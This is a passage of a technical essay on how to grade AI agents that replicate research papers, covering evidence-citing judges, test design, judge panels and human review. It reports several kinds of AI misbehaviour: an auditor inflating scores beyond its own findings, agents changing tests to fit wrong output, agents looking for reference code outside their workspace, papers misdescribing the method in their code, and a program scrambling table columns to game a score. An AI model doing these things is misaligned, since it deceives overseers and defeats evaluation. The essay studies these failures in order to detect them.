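3. To pass the criterion, the judge must give a file, a line range and an exact copy of the lines, and explain what they do. To fail it, the judge must give either the lines that conflict with the paper or a record of the searches that found nothing.
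4. A program confirms that the copied lines are at that location and that they ran when the graders executed `reproduce.sh`.
5. If the criterion describes behaviour with a known correct output, the graders run a test.
6. A program works out the verdict from these findings by a fixed rule. The judge doesn't set the score.
7. A person decides the cases that the rule leaves open.

The rule in step 6 could look like this.

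| Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The copied lines are not in the file | open |
| The lines exist, but nothing in the run calls them | unmet |
| The lines exist, but the run crashed before it reached them | open |
| The lines ran and the test failed | unmet |
| The lines ran and the test passed | met |
| The lines ran, no test is possible, and the judge reports no conflict with the paper | met, but untested |

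Step 2 includes the authors' code because papers leave out so much. *The Last Human-Written Paper* compared 8,921 of PaperBench's requirements with the 23 papers they came from, and found that the papers fully specified only 45.4% of the requirements overall and 37.3% of those about code. Step 3 extends the citation requirement that reduced false complaints in Kumar and colleagues' tests.

### A false pass that the procedure catches

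In the classifier example, the judge credited a comparison of predictions that the code never makes. Under step 3, the judge has to copy the lines that make this comparison. It might produce the following, supposedly from line 3 of `losses.py`:

```python
consistency = mean_squared_error(pred, pred_altered)
```

The program opens the file, finds `consistency = 0.0` on that line and rejects the evidence. This takes a fraction of a second and needs no second model.

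The omission would be harder to spot if the repository also contained a correct consistency function in `extras.py` that the training script never imports. The judge could copy that function exactly, so the first half of step 4 would succeed. The second half would fail because a coverage report (a record of which lines ran) would show that the function did not run.

A coverage report can miss a term that has no effect. If the script calculates the term correctly but then multiplies it by a weight of 0, every line still runs. The report also can't separate good code from bad when a run crashes early, so the rule leaves that case open.

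Models often refer to things that don't exist, and a simple program can find these references. *The Last Human-Written Paper* proposes publishing research as a structured package that links each claim to the experiments supporting it. An AI agent compiled 30 such packages, and a program checked their format and whether every item they referred to existed. All 30 failed the first check. References to missing items were the most common fault, at 42% of failures, and the agent needed at most three rounds to fix each package. The agent made these errors while compiling packages, not grading them, but a judge could also cite items that don't exist.

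### A false pass that the procedure misses

Suppose that the judge is grading `bin_reward`, which clips rewards instead of rescaling them, and copies this line from `helpers.py`:

```python
clipped = min(max(reward, 0.0), 1.0)
```

According to the judge, the line "rescales the reward to between 0 and 1". The line exists and it ran, so step 4 succeeds. The judge then writes a test to check that the two ends of the range, rewards of −1 and 1, go into bins 0 and 31 respectively, and the function passes it.

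| Reward | Correct bin | Bin in the submission |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 22 |
| 1 | 31 | 31 |

Clipping and rescaling produce the same results at both ends of the range but different results in between, so the criterion is wrongly passed despite a genuine quotation, a coverage report and a successful test. The record still makes the mistake easier to find, because a person who reads the quoted line next to the judge's explanation can see the problem in seconds, without searching the repository.

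*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in a system that runs experiments and writes papers about them. A program records every value the experiments produce and rejects a draft if a number in the abstract, experiments or results section is not in the record. In one run, the system compared eight versions of cross-validation, a way of estimating a model's accuracy by repeatedly holding back part of the data. All eight had a measured bias of exactly zero, so the experiment couldn't show any difference between them. The draft passed the check because the zeros were real measurements.

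The check is still worth having. When Liu and colleagues switched it off, the number of acceptable papers on ten topics rose from three to five, but three of the five contained values that no run had produced. The check can establish where a number came from, but a separate check is needed to establish what the number means.

### Judges that search the repository themselves

Step 1 calls for an agentic judge, which can open files and run commands. Such a judge could follow a call from `encoder.py` to `helpers.py`, but it also chooses where to look, so it can miss anything outside its search.

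*The Last Human-Written Paper* tested an agentic judge called the "Rigor Auditor", which reads a research package and reports faults in the argument without running any code. The team planted five faults in each of 23 packages based on PaperBench's papers, and the auditor found 95 of the 115.

| Planted fault | Found |
|---|---|
| A claim that cites a non-existent experiment | 23 of 23 |
| A claim that goes far beyond its evidence | 23 of 23 |
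| A claim for an approach that the package records as a dead end | 23 of 23 |
| A claim with no statement of what would disprove it | 21 of 23 |
| An experiment that cites a non-existent claim | 5 of 23 |

The first and last faults are both broken references, but the auditor found every fault of the first kind and missed most of the last. It worked through the package claim by claim, so it rarely came across an experiment that belonged to no real claim. The paper recommends giving that check to a program that goes through every experiment. A judge that starts from a rubric could similarly miss code that no criterion mentions, such as a line that overwrites the results after training. The program's list in step 1 at least shows which files the judge never opened.

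The planted faults were fairly obvious, and the packages were far more orderly than an agent's repository, so the same auditor would probably score below its overall 83% on a real submission.

### Findings first, then the score

The auditor was much worse at turning its findings into scores. It rated each package from 1 to 5 on six qualities and gave an overall grade based on the average rating. For 17 of the 23 packages, it rounded the average up just enough to reach the threshold for acceptance.

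The grader's scores also contradicted its own findings. In 22 of the 23 packages, it correctly flagged the claim for a dead-end approach as a critical fault. Its instructions required a score of 1 or 2 for the affected quality in such cases, but it gave a 3 or 4 every time.

*The Last Human-Written Paper* concludes that models should report findings and a program should compute the grade from them. Suppose a judge scores the six qualities 4, 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3, and a package needs an average of 3.7 to pass. The average is 3.67, which a judge might report as 3.7, but a program would apply the threshold exactly and fail the package. If the rule also caps any quality with a critical fault at 2, such a fault in one of the qualities scored 4 lowers the average to 3.33.

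PaperBench already uses a program to combine the verdicts into a score. With findings-first scoring, the program would also compute each verdict. This approach could help Paper2Code more, because its judge sets the overall score freely.

The idea is sensible but untested, since the paper proposes it for a future version of the auditor. A fixed rule also can't correct a wrong finding. The judge could still be lenient by calling a critical fault minor, so the rule must define severity in terms that leave little room for choice, such as "a component named in the criterion is absent".

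### Rerunning the results and reading the method

Checking a result and checking a method can lead to very different conclusions about the same work. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) audited 75 papers that five AI research systems had written about five problems in computer systems, such as cutting the cost of moving data between cloud providers. It checked each paper against its own code, which is much the same comparison a replication judge makes between an agent's code and someone else's paper.

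In the first check, they reran the submitted code on the task's official scoring program and compared the result with the score in the paper. Because some scores vary from run to run, they ran the program five times and allowed a relative difference of:

max(1%, 3σ ÷ |s̄|)

Here s̄ is the average of the five scores and σ is their standard deviation. With an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 0.4, the tolerance is 2.4%, so any reported score from 48.8 to 51.2 would pass.

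In the second check, a language model read the paper's method section alongside the code several times, and the majority verdict counted. Simplified descriptions were acceptable, and a paper failed only if it described a fundamentally different algorithm from the one in the code.

| System | Reported score reproduced | Method matched the code |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
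| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 12 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 14 of 15 |

The first column has fewer papers because scores on one task depend on hardware speed. The table leaves out the fifth system, Sakana's AI Scientist-v2, because its design conflicted with the benchmark in a way that distorted the method check.

DeepScientist's scores were nearly all genuine, but two thirds of its papers described a different algorithm from the one that produced the score. Rerunning the code alone would not have revealed this mismatch.

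Problems with the rerun, rather than fabrication, explain AutoResearchClaw's low figure in the first column. Five of its 15 programs relied on helper files that were missing during the rerun, and one task's scoring program differed from the version the system had used. A grader therefore needs to find out why a rerun failed before counting it against a submission. The mismatches between the methods in AutoResearchClaw's papers and its code are harder to excuse. The part of the system that wrote the papers had no access to the details of the code, and checking the numbers in a paper doesn't prevent the system from inventing a method.

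Meng and colleagues built both the audit and the system that did best in it, and also adapted the rival systems to the benchmark. People confirmed every problem the audit flagged in the scores but checked only a sample of the verdicts on methods, so the second column is less certain than the first.

Even simple matching programs make mistakes. ScientistOne tags each number in its papers with the line of the experiment log it came from, and a program checks whether the two agree to within 5%. Twelve of the 639 numbers failed. Most of these were false alarms, such as the "80" in "80GB GPU", which the program treated as an experimental result.

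### Replacing judgement with tests

Some benchmarks avoid language-model judges by fixing the form of the answer in advance. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) does this for finite element analysis, which calculates how a structure bends or vibrates by dividing it into small pieces. Each of the paper's 17 tasks specifies a function's name, inputs, outputs and method. A program runs the submitted function on preset inputs and compares its outputs with those of a reference implementation. The paper also describes SciCode, an earlier benchmark that splits scientists' research problems into smaller parts and tests the answer to each.

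Fixing the function's name and inputs lets benchmark designers write the tests beforehand, but it also removes part of the task, because an agent replicating a paper normally has to work out which functions it needs. A benchmark could compromise by requiring a few named functions, such as `bin_reward`, and leaving the rest of the design to the agent.

Tests are well suited to catching code that does something other than what was intended, a mistake that judges find hard to spot. *The Last Human-Written Paper* cites benchmarks from 2024 and 2025, including ResearchCodeBench, in which even the strongest models correctly implemented fewer than 40% of new research contributions. Mistakes of this kind were the main problem.

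A model that is good at writing code isn't necessarily good at testing it. Hamdi and colleagues asked 15 models to write tests for the 17 tasks, and counted a test as successful only if it accepted the reference implementation and rejected versions with known faults. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the most functions correctly in one attempt (87.1%), but only 49.9% of its tests succeeded. GPT-6 Astra wrote 82.4% of the functions correctly and had the highest test success rate, at 82.6%.

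The same standard could apply to the tests in step 5. A correct `bin_reward` function passes the judge's test at −1 and 1, but so does one that clips. Running the test on deliberately faulty versions would reveal this weakness if at least one of them clipped.

An agent's own tests are poor evidence that its code is right. Hamdi and colleagues examined 249 runs in which an agent could execute and check its code but still submitted wrong code. In 73% of these runs, the agent tested too narrow a range of situations. In 70%, it relied on general properties, such as the symmetry of a matrix, that wrong code can also have. In 28.5%, the test contained the same mistake as the code. Kimi K3, for example, misread a material parameter and used the misreading in both its function and its tests' expected answers, so the tests passed.

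In another 12% of cases, the agent changed the test, or how it interpreted the result, to fit the wrong output. These percentages cover only failed runs, and language models assigned the labels. They are still a good reason for graders to write their own tests without looking at the agent's.

In 15 of the 249 runs, the agent edited its code after testing it and submitted the untested version. Graders could make a similar mistake by applying a coverage report from one version of a repository to another. Storing a hash with each piece of evidence would prevent this, because a hash is a short fingerprint that changes whenever a file does.

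Graders also have to keep the reference implementation away from the agent. In preliminary runs, some agents looked for the reference code outside their workspace, so Hamdi and colleagues isolated the later runs.

### What tests cannot grade

A test compares outputs, so it can't distinguish two methods that give the same output on the inputs it uses. This matters when a paper's contribution is the method itself. If a paper proposes a faster way to sort data, an ordinary sorting function would pass every test of correctness. A grader would have to read the code or measure its speed to find that the agent hadn't implemented the new method.

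Tests are also of little use for requirements about experimental design. In an ablation, for example, researchers remove one component of a system to measure its contribution. A program can confirm that the ablation ran, but someone usually has to read the code to decide whether the agent removed the right component and left everything else unchanged. AutoResearchClaw has a program that checks for ablations with identical code before they run. This catches one obvious failure, but not an ablation that removes the wrong component.

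The accuracy of a trained network is harder to check than the output of `bin_reward`, whose correct value is known exactly. Accuracy varies with the random seed and may take days of computing to measure. A test on a small dataset can show that the loss falls as expected, but not that the full experiment would reach the published accuracy.

### When the code has run and the verdict is still wrong

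Running the original code doesn't settle whether a study is reproducible either. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *PaperRepro*, built a system that assesses social-science papers by running the authors' code and comparing the output with the published tables and figures. They tested it on REPRO-Bench, a set of 112 papers with reproducibility scores based largely on earlier checks by researchers:

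- 1 means that the main findings can't be reproduced.
- 2 means that they can, but the code has small errors or inconsistencies.
- 3 means that they can, with small differences in presentation, such as rounding.
- 4 means that they can be fully reproduced.

PaperRepro gave the right score to 44.6% of the papers. The team then found and corrected problems in 13 of the benchmark's entries, which raised the figure to 50.9%. Accuracy was 75.0% on the papers whose code was easiest to run and 33.3% on the hardest.

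The 50.9% accuracy is only slightly better than a system would get by giving every paper a 4 without running anything. That system would be right 45.5% of the time, because 51 of the 112 papers in the corrected benchmark have a score of 4. It would also approve all 22 papers whose findings can't be reproduced, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of a grader.

Many of the errors came from code that never ran properly, but plenty occurred even when the code ran successfully. In the original benchmark, 92 papers had a score of 2, 3 or 4. PaperRepro placed 60 of them in that range, which suggests that it had obtained usable results. The published percentages imply that it gave only 33 of those 60 the correct score. It correctly identified just 14% of the papers with a score of 2, which means that the output supports the findings but the code contains a fault. In a few cases, it gave a high score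 to code that differed substantially from the paper.

PaperRepro used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models would probably do better, especially at installing software. It uses separate agents to run the code and to score the results, and it scored 13 of 30 sampled papers correctly. It scored only 9 correctly when one agent did both jobs, possibly because long execution logs distracted the agent from the comparison, and 8 when the scoring agent could not look at tables and figures directly. The sample is too small for precise estimates, but both results suggest that a replication judge should be given a short record of the run along with the actual outputs, including any plots.

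### Panels, votes and adjudicators

A benchmark can also have several judges grade the same criterion. This removes some errors, but only those that the judges don't share.

Suppose each of three judges passes 17% of unmet criteria. If their mistakes are independent, a majority will wrongly pass an unmet criterion with probability 3 × 0.17² × 0.83 + 0.17³, or about 8%, which is less than half the rate for a single judge.

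Suppose that 10 of those 17 percentage points come from a shared cause, such as a file that none of the judges received. All three judges make these mistakes together, so the majority's false-pass rate is about 12%. Adding more judges cannot bring it below 10%.

Judges from different developers may share fewer blind spots than three copies of one model. But they will still make the same mistake if they all read the same misleading docstring, incomplete set of files or faulty reference.

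A majority vote can do worse than a single judge. In the audit by Meng and colleagues, one program broke the rules of the task by scrambling the columns of a table to get a better score. Only two of five judges flagged it, so the majority cleared it. If each judge independently has a 40% chance of detecting such a trick, a majority of five will detect it only 32% of the time, but at least one judge will detect it 92% of the time. For rare and serious faults, letting a single objection trigger a review is therefore better than counting votes, although it will produce more false alarms.

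Hamdi and colleagues used a panel of models and an adjudicator to label why the agents' checks had failed in the 249 wrong submissions. Three models from different developers, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, each received the task, the record of the agent's session, the submitted code, the reference implementation and the test results. They assigned labels independently and gave a short reason for each. If all three chose exactly the same set of labels, that set was final. Otherwise, the case went to the adjudicator, GPT-6 Astra.

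The adjudicator saw the original material and the judges' reasons, but not which model had written each reason. It was told not to follow the majority or defer to any one judge, and it could add a label that all three had missed. One judge with good evidence could therefore prevail over two without it, which can't happen in a majority vote.

The judges agreed completely on 104 cases, and the other 145 (58%) went to the adjudicator. That share is high partly because disagreement over a single label was enough to send a case there. For individual labels, agreement beyond chance (kappa) ranged from 0.55 for tests that were too permissive to 0.88 for code that the agent had changed after testing. Judges can identify changed code by comparing two versions of a file, whereas deciding that a test is too permissive requires an opinion about how strict it should be.

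Nobody reviewed the 104 unanimous cases, so a mistake shared by all the judges would go unnoticed. The adjudicator also came from the same developer as one of the judges, so it may have favoured that judge's reasoning even with the names hidden. Hamdi and colleagues acknowledge that some labels may be wrong. They don't compare the final labels with a set made by people, so the study shows how to organise a panel without measuring its accuracy.

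Liu and colleagues used a simpler method to compare research systems. Two AI reviewers scored each criterion in parallel, and any criterion on which they differed by more than 0.20 was graded again. The final score was the average, with fixed weights of 25% for the code, 25% for its execution and 50% for the analysis of the results. Because only disagreement triggered regrading, an error would go unchecked if both reviewers gave 0.9 to a component that didn't exist.

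Having a second model test the first one's work can help, but it still lets errors through. Hamdi and colleagues had one model write each function and another test it, with Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each taking both roles. The tester could run the function but not read its source code, and only the tester could approve it for submission. With Astra writing and Fable testing, 92.9% of submissions were correct, compared with 82.4% when Astra worked alone in a single attempt. But Astra couldn't run its code when working alone, so the separate tester may not explain the whole difference. Across both pairings, the testers approved all 170 submissions, 16 of which were wrong.

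### What to send to a person

Human review is practical only if the earlier steps settle most criteria. The judges that Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared disagreed on about 18% of criteria. If two judges disagreed at that rate on an average PaperBench rubric, a person would have to settle about 74 of its 416 criteria. At up to 15 minutes each, that could take 18 hours per submission.

The rubric's weights can shorten the list, because a criterion that controls a third of the total score deserves a person's attention before one that controls a thousandth. The evidence record should also make each check faster, because the reviewer starts with the quoted lines, the relevant passage of the paper and the test result.

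The reviewer should also check a random sample of the verdicts that the rule has settled, since disagreement between judges can't reveal the mistakes they share. If the reviewer checks 60 randomly chosen passes and finds no errors, the share of false passes among all the settled passes is probably below 5%. The sample should cover many submissions, because 60 criteria from the same repository could all depend on the same misread function.
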